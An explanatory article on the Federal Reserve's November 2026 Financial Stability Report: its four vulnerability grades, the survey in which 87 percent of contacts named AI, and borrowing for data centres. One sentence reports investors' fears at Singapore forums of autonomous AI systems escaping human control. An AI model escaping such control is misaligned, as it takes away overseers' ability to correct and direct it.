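# The Federal Reserve's November 2026 warning about AI and US financial stability

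## What the Federal Reserve published in November 2026

The Financial Stability Report assesses weaknesses in the US financial system. The Board of Governors, which heads the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the "Fed"), publishes it twice a year. The edition of 13 November 2026 contained the Board's first detailed look at how companies pay for the data centres behind artificial intelligence, and a survey in which financiers outside the Fed named AI more often than any other risk. Three days later Michael Barr, one of the Board's governors, gave a speech in Milan on AI and financial stability. He warned that AI agents, systems that act for their users as well as answering questions, could speed up bank runs. These statements came from different people answering different questions, though news coverage often merged them into a single verdict by the Fed.

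The series began with the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2018). The Board says it publishes the reports to help the public understand financial stability and to make the Fed accountable for its views on it. In the May 2026 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Board defined stability as the ability of banks, other lenders and markets to supply the finance that households, communities and businesses need, and to keep supplying it after an adverse event. Under this definition, share prices could fall a long way without the system becoming unstable, provided lenders kept lending.

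The report is not binding, but the assessment behind it informs the Fed's regulatory decisions. One such decision is setting the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that the Fed can require large banks to hold when the risk of unusual losses is high.

### Debt, equity and default

A company can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares in itself. Borrowing creates debt, which the company must repay with interest on an agreed schedule, however its business performs. Selling shares raises equity, and the buyers own part of the company and have a claim on whatever is left after it pays its debts. A bond is a debt that investors can trade, so a lender who wants the money back early can sell the bond. Default is a borrower's failure to pay as agreed, and lenders charge more to borrowers who seem more likely to default. The spread is the difference between the interest rate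 on a company's bonds and the rate on US government bonds of similar length. Narrow spreads mean that lenders see little risk of default or accept little extra interest for taking the risk.

The mix of debt and equity determines who loses when an investment goes wrong. Suppose a firm buys a building for $100 million, using $20 million of its owners' money and an $80 million loan. If the building loses a tenth of its value, its value still covers the loan, but the owners have lost half of their stake. If it loses a quarter, the owners have nothing left and the lender is $5 million short. Using borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy is called leverage. Banks also use leverage, and their main lenders are their depositors.

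### Shocks and vulnerabilities

The Board distinguishes between shocks and vulnerabilities, both of which are commonly called "risks". A shock is an adverse event that may or may not happen, such as a fall in share prices. A vulnerability is a lasting weakness, such as high debt, that would make a shock do more damage. The Board explained in the May edition that shocks are inherently hard to predict, whereas staff can watch vulnerabilities build up or recede. Most of the report therefore covers four categories of vulnerability.

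The first category is asset valuations. When prices are high compared with what the assets earn or past norms, they have further to fall, and the Board considers high prices a frequent sign that investors have become more willing to take risks. The second category is borrowing by businesses and households. Heavily indebted firms and families have to cut spending when their incomes drop, which slows the economy and causes losses for their lenders.

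Leverage in the financial sector has its own category because losses at financial firms can hurt borrowers who had no part in them. A bank, insurer or fund with little capital may have to stop lending, sell assets or close after a loss. Funding risk, the last category, arises because many institutions promise to return investors' money at short notice but put it into assets that are slow to sell. If enough investors want to leave at once, the institution has to sell quickly at poor prices, which lowers the value of similar assets that others hold.

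A fall in the share prices of AI companies, for example, would be a shock. The harm that followed would depend on how high prices had been, how much the companies owed, how much investors had borrowed to invest, and whether funds could meet withdrawal requests.

The report ends with a chapter on possible shocks. *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that the Federal Reserve chooses them by asking policymakers, community groups and people in the markets which events would worry them most. The Board then considers how such events might spread, given the vulnerabilities it has already found. It also concedes that its framework may miss risks that are new or hard to quantify. That caveat applies to AI because some of the borrowing for data centres is through private loans, which make the total hard to measure.

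### The four verdicts

The November edition uses data up to 28 October 2026, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, goes through the Board's assessments category by category.

The Board judged asset valuation pressures to be elevated, with prices in most markets near the top of their historical ranges. It attributed high share prices partly to enthusiasm for AI, though concern about companies' spending and borrowing plans had tempered that enthusiasm. The ratio of share prices to expected earnings for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had fallen over the past year but was still above its historical median. The ratio fell because earnings forecasts rose, so the decline means shares are cheaper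 only if companies earn the forecast profits.

Overall borrowing by businesses and households was moderate. Business debt continued to shrink slowly relative to the economy but remained in the top quarter of its historical range. Household debt was below its median. Most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes, though late payments on car loans were still well above normal. But debt used to pay for computing infrastructure had grown rapidly over the past year. Borrowers were also using more types of this debt, including private loans and financing for single projects as well as ordinary corporate bonds.

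The Board described vulnerabilities from leverage in the financial sector as notable, but judged the banking system sound and resilient. Banks reported capital close to record levels, though they still had sizeable unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets. The concern was mainly about leverage outside the banks. Leverage at hedge funds, private investment pools for wealthy and institutional clients, was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a few funds accounted for much of it. The largest life insurers also had high leverage by historical standards.

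Funding risk was moderate. Banks relied much less on uninsured deposits, those above the federal insurance limit, than at the 2022 peak. The owners of these deposits have the most to lose if a bank fails. Business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms, were under more strain, and some continued to limit how much investors could withdraw.

These four grades are unchanged from May, even though the number of outside contacts worried about AI rose sharply between the two editions. The Federal Reserve's *Overview* (2026) of the spring edition also lists valuation pressures as elevated, business and household borrowing as moderate, financial leverage as notable and funding risk as moderate.

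The Board did give more attention to AI. The November edition has a new section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", and Lichtenberg found nothing equivalent in the five previous editions, which go back to 2024. The nearest was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading in November 2025. The new section gives figures for the borrowing and for a larger set of commitments that companies do not record as debt. According to *聯儲局調查*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, the Board concluded that the links between data-centre companies, public credit markets, private lenders and special financing vehicles are a vulnerability that needs close monitoring. This warning about one industry's financing is compatible with a moderate grade for borrowing as a whole, since that grade covers every business and household in the country.

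### "Advanced computing" and "super intelligence"

In the November edition, the Board uses "advanced computing" for borrowing that pays for data centres, chips and related infrastructure. AI is the reason for most of the recent interest in this category, but it is not quite the same as "AI debt", because a data centre can also run ordinary cloud services. Lichtenberg, writing for a general audience, refers instead to AI commitments.

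The Board used the other term, "super intelligence", in explaining why share prices were high. Researchers generally write it as one word and use it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. *美联储警示* (2026), a short notice from Yicai (第一财经), quoted the passage and pointed out that this is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Board was describing investors' enthusiasm for AI in general and made no forecast about machines that surpass people.

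### Who said what

The Fed surveyed its contacts in September and October, and the report's data ended on 28 October. The US midterm elections followed, and on 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026) carried the Board's announcement on Friday 13 November. The Board had examined Nvidia's guarantees to other firms, but neither its analysis nor the survey answers could reflect the company's change of chief executive.

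Governor Barr spoke in Milan on Monday 16 November. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026) opens by describing the speech as the fourth he had devoted entirely to AI in a year. The same day, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said separately that Board staff had begun to model scenarios for AI, ranging from a boom in growth to a disappointment.

The four verdicts, the section on data centres and the analysis of what might happen if AI companies' profits fell short are the Board's own. The Board noted that investment in AI had been an important source of US growth in 2026. It reasoned that an unexpected drop in earnings could lower share prices, tighten credit and reduce investment, and that high leverage in parts of the financial sector could make these effects worse. The Board was describing how damage could spread, not predicting that earnings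 would drop.

The survey appears in a box in the same report, which is one reason readers confuse the two. Twenty-three people at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms answered it, and 87 percent of them named AI as a salient risk, meaning a possible shock they considered important for the next 12 to 18 months. The Fed chooses whom to contact and publishes the results, but says the answers do not represent its views.

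Barr's speech does not commit the other governors, but it deserves attention because, as a governor, he has a vote on the Board and access to its research. Parts of the speech rest directly on the report. Barr's figure of more than $3 trillion for the largest technology companies' unrecorded commitments came from the Board, so the speech does not independently confirm it. The warning about bank runs was Barr's own argument.

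Versions of the claim that "the Fed names AI as the top risk" circulated widely, but the claim confuses the Fed's own view with the views of the contacts it surveyed. The Thai news site RYT9 ran a headline on 14 November 2026 that translates roughly as "Fed points to AI as the number one risk to the financial system", although its article clearly describes survey answers. 樊 opens with a list of the main risks ahead as though the Fed had identified them, when the contacts had named them. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) did credit the survey in its headline, but presented the risk that people named most often as the biggest one.

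The number of people who mention a risk does not measure how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Contacts thought that cyberattacks and doubts about the sustainability of government debt could have the most severe consequences, even though fewer of them named either than named AI. These categories overlap somewhat, because the worries that contacts listed under AI included AI-driven cyberattacks.

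The Board grades four kinds of vulnerability, and AI is not one of them. It considers AI within those categories, as a cause of high share prices and a reason for new borrowing. The "top risk" ranking comes only from the survey, and it can change quickly. In the spring, contacts ranked geopolitical risks first and an oil shock second, though no contact had mentioned an oil shock the previous autumn.

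## The survey in which 87 percent of contacts named AI

The "top risk" ranking comes from a survey by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the Fed's 12 regional banks. Twice a year they ask a small group of outside professionals which shocks could do the most harm. For the November 2026 edition, they questioned 23 contacts in September and October, including some at broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves.

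The Federal Reserve published the exact question with the results of the two previous rounds. Staff asked which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would, "if realized", have the greatest negative impact on the functioning of the US financial system. Contacts could give more than one answer, and the published figure for each is the percentage of contacts who gave it. A shock therefore counts the same whether a contact considered it the gravest danger or added it as an afterthought.

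The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, reported the five most common answers for autumn 2026. AI came first, with 87 percent. A general fall in the price of risk assets, such as shares and lower-rated bonds, came second with 52 percent. Higher long-term interest rates followed with 48 percent, then cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt with 43 percent each. In a group of 23, that is 20, 12, 11, 10 and 10 people. On average, each contact named nearly three of these five risks.

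Eight more contacts named AI than named the second most common answer, whereas in the spring the top two answers were only one contact apart.

### What contacts meant by "AI"

The Fed's summary, quoted by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), groups contacts' worries about AI into three areas. One was high share prices, which could fall if profits disappoint and pull down the wider market. Another was cybersecurity, where contacts worried about both attacks by sophisticated hostile actors and damage that advanced AI models might themselves cause. The third was the complex financing of AI projects. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) adds that contacts were uncertain what returns companies would earn on their very large capital spending.

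Two people who answered "AI" might therefore have expected quite different events, one a stock market slump and the other a bank unable to process payments. Neither 信報財經新聞 nor 樊 gives a count for each worry. If the staff had listed the three areas as separate answers, each might have been well below 87 percent, and possibly none would have received more than the 12 mentions for a correction in risk assets.

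Several of the other leading answers also overlap with AI. A contact who feared a collapse in the shares of AI companies could reasonably have answered "AI", "correction in risk assets" or both. In the spring round, several of the contacts who worried about such a correction told the staff that doubts about AI valuations could trigger it. AI-driven cyberattacks create the same overlap. The answer about interest rates is also linked to AI. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) point out in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that higher government bond yields could depress the value of AI-related assets. Investors value a company partly on profits they expect years from now, and those profits are worth less today when safe bonds pay more.

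The overlap makes the 87 percent figure hard to interpret. A broad label gets more mentions than a narrow one, which would exaggerate AI's lead. But the three contacts who did not name AI may have had it in mind when they gave another answer, in which case the figure would slightly understate concern about AI.

### From 30 percent to 87 percent in a year

AI is a recent arrival among the leading answers. The table gives the last four rounds, with percentages converted to people.

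| Round | Contacts | Most-named shock | Contacts who named AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | Risks to global trade | Not on the published chart |
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | Policy uncertainty (14 people) | 7 (30 percent) |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | Geopolitical risks (15 people) | 10 (50 percent) |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | AI (20 people) | 20 (87 percent) |

The Federal Reserve's chart for spring 2025 lists 14 answers, and AI is not among them. According to an article on the investment site Longport, 9 percent of contacts named AI in that round, which would be two people. The figure is second-hand, but so few mentions would be consistent with AI's absence from the chart. *US Fed survey finds surge in market practitioners' concerns over AI* (Roland, 2025) reports the same 9 percent for higher long-term interest rates, which are also missing from the chart.

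Six months later Schroeder reported for Reuters that AI had emerged as a stability risk, named by 30 percent of contacts. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed: Policy uncertainty, AI sentiment pose financial stability risks* (2025) likewise treated it as a new concern. Contacts were then thinking mainly about the stock market. Enthusiasm for AI had driven much of the recent rise in US shares, and they feared that a change of mood could cause large losses, weaken the labour market and tighten credit.

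By spring 2026 the worry had spread beyond share prices. Contacts mentioned that borrowing was funding more of the capital spending and that widespread use of AI might weaken the labour market. In the autumn round, the three main themes in the Fed's summary were share prices, cyberattacks and complex financing, and jobs were no longer among them. The three percentages therefore do not measure agreement with one fixed statement. Some of the increase probably reflects more people worrying about AI, and some may reflect the label covering more concerns.

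According to 樊, the answers that gained most since the spring were AI, higher long-term interest rates and cyberattacks. Because mentions of cyberattacks also rose, the increase in AI mentions cannot be mainly due to contacts moving a worry about hacking from "cyberattacks" to "AI".

Investors outside the Fed's circle had also grown more worried about AI. AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) described two conferences on 7 October, in the middle of the survey period, where investors and policymakers discussed AI risks. Their fears, once centred on inflated share prices, now extended to autonomous systems escaping human control. A week later, Vamvakidis and Wu named an AI-driven market correction, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks as the three key risks to global markets. All three were among the contacts' five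 leading answers.

This agreement supports the survey somewhat, since the IMF did its own analysis to produce its list. The support is weaker than if the two were independent, because market professionals read the IMF's publications and follow the same news as its economists, and some of the contacts may have answered after the article appeared.

### How quickly the leading answer changes

The survey's past results give some reason for caution about any one ranking. investingLive reported that US government debt led the autumn 2024 round, in which staff surveyed 24 contacts, and that persistent inflation had fallen from first to fifth in six months. Including the four rounds in the table, six consecutive rounds have had six different leaders: inflation, government debt, global trade, policy uncertainty, geopolitical risks and AI.

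Answers tend to follow events. Trade led in spring 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcements were unsettling markets. An oil shock came close to first place in spring 2026, just after the conflict with Iran broke out. That spring, 14 of the 20 contacts named oil and 15 named geopolitical risk, but neither was among the five leading answers in the autumn.

The share of contacts who named higher long-term interest rates varied even more. Two of 22 named them in spring 2025, and 10 of 23 did that autumn. The answer fell to tenth on the spring 2026 chart, then rose again in the latest round, when 11 of 23 contacts named it.

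Staff ask contacts to look 12 to 18 months ahead, but a list that changes every six months seems to describe investors' current worries better than the threats they will face a year later. Contacts may still be right to change their answers when circumstances change. Unlike trade or oil, AI has risen over three consecutive rounds, so it looks less like a reaction to a single event, though three rounds is a short history.

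### What 20 people out of 23 can show

The group is too small for the percentages to be as precise as they look. Each contact in the autumn round accounts for more than four percentage points, so if two of the people who named AI had left it out, the headline figure would have been 78 percent.

A standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval. Suppose the contacts were a random sample from a large population of market professionals, and call the true share of that population who would name AI *p*. A method due to the statistician Edwin Wilson keeps every value of *p* that lies reasonably close to the observed result:

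|20/23 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/23)

The square root is the typical amount by which a random sample of 23 would miss the true share, and about 95 percent of such samples would miss by no more than 1.96 times that amount. Solving for *p* gives a range of roughly 68 to 95 percent. The same calculation gives 30 to 70 percent for spring (10 of 20) and 16 to 51 percent for autumn 2025 (7 of 23).

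The spring and autumn 2026 ranges just touch, but if opinion in the population had not changed, two random samples of these sizes would differ by this much only about 2 percent of the time. That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small groups. The earlier increase, from 7 of 23 to 10 of 20, is less convincing because chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time.

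All of these calculations assume random sampling, but the Fed did not sample at random. New York Fed staff approached people they already deal with when gathering market intelligence. They did not draw names from a list of all market professionals, so the 87 percent does not clearly apply to any larger population. The contacts work in finance and do not include the technology companies building the data centres or the households whose savings may depend on them. A larger survey of similar contacts would narrow the ranges above but would not fix these problems.

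The contacts' answers are also not independent, because the contacts follow the same markets and read many of the same analysts. A single persuasive argument could sway several of them at once, in which case 20 mentions would be weaker evidence than 20 views formed separately.

A reader also cannot tell how many people answered more than once, because the Fed's accounts of the two previous rounds describe the contacts only by type of firm. If all 20 spring contacts had returned in the autumn with three newcomers, at least 17 of the returning contacts must have named AI, and at least seven of them must have added it since the spring. That would be good evidence that informed people had changed their minds. If most of the group was new, some of the rise could come from who was chosen.

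The survey is more useful as a guide to what the Fed's market contacts think. These contacts trade, lend and advise, so a worry that nearly all of them share may influence what they buy and how much interest they demand. Their work also gives them a close view of deals that public statistics capture late or only in part. The survey is good evidence that concern about AI had become very common among these contacts by October 2026, and the increase since spring was probably real within that group.

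### Most named, most likely and most damaging

This survey cannot show how likely a shock is, because staff did not ask. With the words "if realized," they asked contacts to assume that the event had already happened. Some presumably ignored far-fetched dangers anyway, but nobody had to estimate whether the chance of a fall in AI shares was one in three or one in thirty.

Although the question asked about harm, the ranking reflects how often contacts named each shock, not how much damage they expected from it. Cyberattacks ranked last of the 12 answers on the chart in autumn 2025 and ninth of 13 in spring 2026, but in both rounds the Fed reported that contacts thought a successful cyberattack could have the most severe consequences. In autumn 2026, contacts judged cyberattacks and government debt to be the two most severe shocks, but each had half as many mentions as AI.

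These findings are compatible because a count of mentions measures how many people listed a shock, not how much worse they thought one shock would be than another. If 20 people expect one event to cause moderate losses and 10 expect another to stop the payment system for a week, the first event gets twice as many mentions, even though the second would be far worse. Comparing the two as risks requires multiplying the loss from each by its probability, and the survey provides neither number.

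Other central banks have designed surveys that separate these ideas. For its *Financial System Survey Highlights* (2026), the Bank of Canada asked respondents to rank the three risks that would hit their own organisation hardest over the next three years. The bank then combined the rankings with how often each kind of risk appeared, giving a first place more weight than a third place. The answers concern respondents' own firms, though, and a shock that one firm survives could still damage the whole system.

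The Bank of England's survey asks firms separately about the sources of risk, the risks they would find hardest to manage, and the risks they think most likely to occur. Radmore reports in *BoE publishes systemic risk survey results* that geopolitical risk came first on all three measures in the first half of 2026, and that a growing number of respondents expected AI to be hard to manage. The survey covers the UK and predates the Fed's autumn round, so it does not contradict the American result, but it shows that a survey can ask directly about likelihood.

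News reports regularly confuse the risk respondents named most often with the one they considered biggest. Torres (2024) wrote that respondents to the autumn 2024 survey saw US government debt as the biggest risk to financial stability, when it was the risk they had named most often. In spring 2026, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that three-quarters of respondents had flagged geopolitical risk as their primary concern, although the published percentages do not identify anyone's primary concern. International Business Times also stretched the survey's scope by presenting the 87 percent as a judgement about US and global stability, but the question printed with the earlier rounds covered only the US system.

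### The Fed's disclaimer

The Fed's disclaimer covers both the Board and the New York Fed, whose staff conduct the survey. Its wording was the same in autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and EconoTimes reported an equivalent disclaimer for November 2026.

The near-term risks the Board chose to examine also differed from the contacts' ranking. In autumn 2025, contacts put policy uncertainty first, but the Board chose higher long-term interest rates, a global slowdown and cyberattacks. In the spring, when half of the contacts named AI, the Board chose cyberattacks, a long conflict in the Middle East and, again, higher long-term rates. AI appeared in that discussion mainly because new models had become better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Cyberattacks were on the Board's list both times, although few contacts had named them.

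## How fast borrowing for data centres has grown

Contacts worried about how companies finance AI projects, and that financing has grown fast. Companies issued more than $680 billion of advanced computing debt in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Board figures reported by Lichtenberg. The monthly average rose from about $11 billion to about $68 billion.

AI now also accounts for a large share of new investment-grade corporate debt, which rating agencies judge to carry a low risk of non-payment. Advanced computing made up less than 6 percent of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2023, and about 31 percent in 2026. These figures exclude lower-rated bonds and private loans. According to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion.

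The Board estimated that borrowers still owed more than $1.1 trillion in public debt tied to advanced computing in October 2026. If that estimate covers the same kinds of debt as the issuance figure, companies took on roughly 60 percent of the total in 2026. Most of the debt would then be too new to have much of a repayment record, and lenders have not yet seen how it performs when demand for computing weakens.

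The true total is higher by an unknown amount because of private credit, meaning loans that are made by funds and other non-bank lenders and not traded on public markets. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Board's issuance figure is also incomplete because it excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a company typically negotiates directly with a few buyers. The figure does include public deals and Rule 144A securities, which large institutions can buy without the issuer registering them for sale to the public.

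The Board also tracked all the recorded debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, including money they borrowed for takeovers or share buybacks. EconoTimes reported that this debt had passed $800 billion by the middle of 2026, but Barr said in Milan that it would do so before the end of the year. The $800 billion overlaps with the $1.1 trillion, which covers computing debt from any borrower, so the two figures cannot be added together. Neither includes the leases and guarantees that the companies do not record as debt.

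### Why companies with so much cash began to borrow

Hyperscalers, very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, used to pay for most of their expansion from operating cash flow. This is the money a business has left from its ordinary operations after paying staff, suppliers, interest and taxes. From 2021 to 2024, the main hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of debt a year, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. In 2025, they issued $121 billion of corporate bonds.

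Much of the change came at the end of that year. Technology companies as a whole issued a record $108.7 billion of bonds in the last three months of 2025, about twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Moody's Analytics data reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

These companies had plenty of income, but their spending grew faster. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft for a Brookings Institution conference in September, added up the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. It rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported a slightly lower projection from a London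 research firm, in which spending would be just below cash flow, leaving almost nothing for dividends, buybacks or acquisitions.

The cost of a single site helps to explain these sums. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimated that a campus drawing 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for new power infrastructure. Running continuously, such a campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 average US households. A one-gigawatt campus, five times as large, costs about $41 billion, or a third of what the hyperscalers raised from bonds in 2025.

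Van Nieuwerburgh projected that companies would complete 183 gigawatts of US capacity by 2032. Investment from 2025 to 2032, including early spending on sites that open later, would total about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year. That total depends on companies finishing what they have planned, and he warns in the draft of construction delays, obsolete equipment and uncertain demand. It is therefore better read as the cost of carrying out current plans than as a forecast of actual spending.

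A company facing rising costs could build more slowly, but it would risk losing customers to a rival with more capacity. It could sell new shares, but that would leave existing owners with a smaller part of the business. Borrowing avoids both problems and suits a project whose costs come years before most of its revenue. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, predicted that the scale of planned investment would force firms to shift from cash flow to debt, with private credit playing a fast-growing part.

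Lenders have so far been willing to lend. Spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little since the spring, according to 樊, and corporate spreads generally were still below their long-run median. But yields on US government bonds had risen significantly. A company pays the government's rate plus the spread, so borrowing had become more expensive even for companies that lenders still trusted to repay.

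### What the St. Louis Fed found in the companies' accounts

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, another of the Fed's regional banks, published a paper on 19 November that shows in more detail where the money came from and where it went. The paper, which is separate from the Board's report, covers ten large US technology companies. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives the main results, grouping the companies into data-centre builders and chipmakers.

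From the last quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the builders together invested an average of $196.4 billion a quarter and had operating cash flow of $197.5 billion. Their net borrowing, which is new debt minus repayments, averaged $30.2 billion a quarter. In a comparison period before the release of ChatGPT it had averaged $3.2 billion. (EconoTimes dates that earlier period to 2012–2018, although it also says that the data begin in 2018.)

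If investment nearly matched cash flow, it may seem odd that the builders borrowed at all. The explanation is that they also paid 13.6 percent of their operating cash flow to shareholders and added 2.2 percent to their cash holdings. In billions of dollars a quarter, their accounts looked roughly like this:

197.5 (operating cash flow) + 30.2 (net borrowing) ≈ 196.4 (investment) + 26.9 (shareholders) + 4.3 (added cash)

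As a group, the builders could only just have covered their investment without borrowing, if they had paid shareholders nothing and saved nothing. Over this period they borrowed partly to keep dividends and buybacks going. They had already halved the share of cash flow going to shareholders, from 27.1 percent, so they have limited room for further cuts. If investment exceeds cash flow, as Van Nieuwerburgh expects for 2026, even ending payouts would not close the gap.

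Comparing the two papers requires caution. The St. Louis Fed's investment figure works out at nearly $790 billion a year, far more than Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for 2025. The St. Louis Fed covers a larger group of companies and includes the first half of 2026, but that probably does not explain the whole difference, so its definition of investment is presumably broader than capital spending. A combined figure also hides differences between companies, and surplus cash at one does not pay for another's data centres.

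The chipmakers, by contrast, generated an average of $41.0 billion a quarter in operating cash flow and invested $22.7 billion. They went from borrowing a net $1.1 billion a quarter to repaying a net $0.8 billion, and raised their payouts to shareholders from 28.1 to 34.4 percent of operating cash flow. One reason the two groups' finances have moved in opposite directions is that the builders' spending on equipment is income for the chipmakers. If the builders cut back, the chipmakers would lose sales at the same time as the builders' lenders were becoming nervous.

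Across all ten companies, debt fell from nearly 30 percent of assets in 2023 to roughly 25 percent in early 2026, which seems to contradict the paper's other results. The ratio fell because assets grew faster than debt. At other listed US companies, it stayed near 34 percent. This is evidence that the group was not heavily indebted, but the calculation leaves out future lease and purchase commitments. It also relies on the value of assets in company accounts, where a chip is recorded at its purchase price and loses value on a set schedule. If a better chip made the old one nearly worthless, the accounts might take some time to show it.

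### Why published totals differ

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from under $300 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Who made the estimate | Amount for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | More than $680 billion by October | Advanced computing debt, in public deals and Rule 144A securities |
| Unnamed market estimate | $599 billion | AI-related debt |
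| Morgan Stanley | Nearly $570 billion | AI-related debt, on a broader definition than Goldman Sachs uses |
| Goldman Sachs | Nearly $500 billion, as of August | AI-related debt |
| Unnamed estimate | About $368 billion | Investment-grade AI-related bonds |
| Bank of England | More than $300 billion over the full year | Bonds from the largest cloud companies |

The two bank estimates come from DWealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*, and the two unnamed ones come from EconoTimes. Reuters reported the Bank of England's figure in its November 2026 article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

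The Fed's total is more than twice the Bank of England's, mainly because it includes many more borrowers and kinds of debt. A developer that borrows to build a data centre and then leases it to Microsoft can be included in the Fed's figure, but its debt is not a Microsoft bond. The $599 billion estimate is harder to compare because EconoTimes doesn't say who produced it or exactly what it covers. EconoTimes warns that neither total is a subset of the other, so the difference of about $80 billion does not represent any particular kind of loan.

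The estimates give a rough idea of who is borrowing. If the largest cloud companies issue a little over $300 billion of bonds in the full year, more than half of the Fed's $680 billion total came from other borrowers, or from the cloud companies through other kinds of debt. The $368 billion estimate for investment-grade bonds is just over half of the Fed's total, which fits 樊's account that investment-grade companies issued most of it. That would leave about $300 billion from borrowers with lower ratings or no rating, though this figure could be well off because the estimates define the debt differently.

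Borrowing in 2026 has grown at least as fast as expected early in the year, whichever definition is used. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers and their joint ventures to issue $250 billion to $300 billion of debt during the year. The Bank of England's later figure is above that range, even though it covers only the hyperscalers' bonds.

Estimates of the outstanding total vary for similar reasons. *Money turning into pixels*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, puts the hyperscalers' senior unsecured bonds at about $520 billion. These are ordinary company bonds, backed by the borrower's general promise to pay and not by specific buildings or chips. The Board's $1.1 trillion also includes debt from smaller companies and individual projects.

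Borrowing on this scale can affect companies outside AI, because they compete for the same savings. The Bank of England suggested in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 that AI investment may be contributing to higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates worldwide. It did not estimate the size of the effect. Higher energy prices and government debt were also pushing rates up.

### The comparison with the telecoms boom

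The Board compared the data-centre build-out with the investment in broadband telecoms of the late 1990s and early 2000s. A 1996 US law opened the telecoms market to more competition, just as the public was starting to use the internet. New and established companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the country and under the oceans. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers were also finding ways to send far more data through each fibre, so capacity grew even faster than the cable network did.

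The resulting glut caused the price of carrying data to collapse, and companies that had borrowed against expected revenue could not pay their lenders. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which had also hidden its costs through accounting fraud, filed in July. Its bankruptcy was the largest in US history at the time.

Much of the fibre eventually became useful. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the two booms, notes that the case for fibre turned out to be right. That did not help the original investors, who needed the traffic to arrive before their debts fell due. The bond manager PIMCO similarly concludes from railways and telecoms that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much investment. Rapid progress in AI is therefore not enough to show that the loans are safe.

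Data centres resemble fibre in that companies are again building before anyone can know how much demand there will be. Technical progress could also create a glut again if better chips or software let one data centre do work that now takes several, although cheaper computing might increase demand enough to use the extra capacity.

The two booms are also similar in size. According to 樊, the Board judged that AI investment may soon outpace that of the 1990s telecoms cycle. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the build-out would be larger relative to the economy than the US telecoms, railway, canal, electrification and highway booms. The claims differ partly because the Board was discussing the current pace of investment, while Van Nieuwerburgh was averaging over plans that run to 2032. The St. Louis Fed also found that AI-related investment added more to US growth in 2025 than information technology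 did during the dot-com boom.

The biggest difference from the telecoms companies of the 1990s is the borrowers' other income. Many of those companies had little income apart from the network they were building, so they missed debt payments when it went unused. Alphabet can pay its bondholders from advertising revenue even if one of its data centres stands idle.

The hyperscalers also started with very little debt. Most entered 2026 owing less than one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or holding more cash than debt, Quartz (2026) reported. Even after borrowing billions more, some would owe only 0.4 to 0.7 times those annual earnings, while the average for US investment-grade companies is just under three times. Early in 2026 the Fed concluded that low debt at most technology firms left them room to borrow more for AI, according to meeting minutes reported by Fortune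 (2026).

This argument is strong for bonds that the richest companies issue themselves, and it makes a wave of WorldCom-style failures among them unlikely. But the Board qualified it, writing that strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. If spending overtakes cash flow, this boom's clearest difference from the telecoms boom will shrink each year that the companies keep building at this pace.

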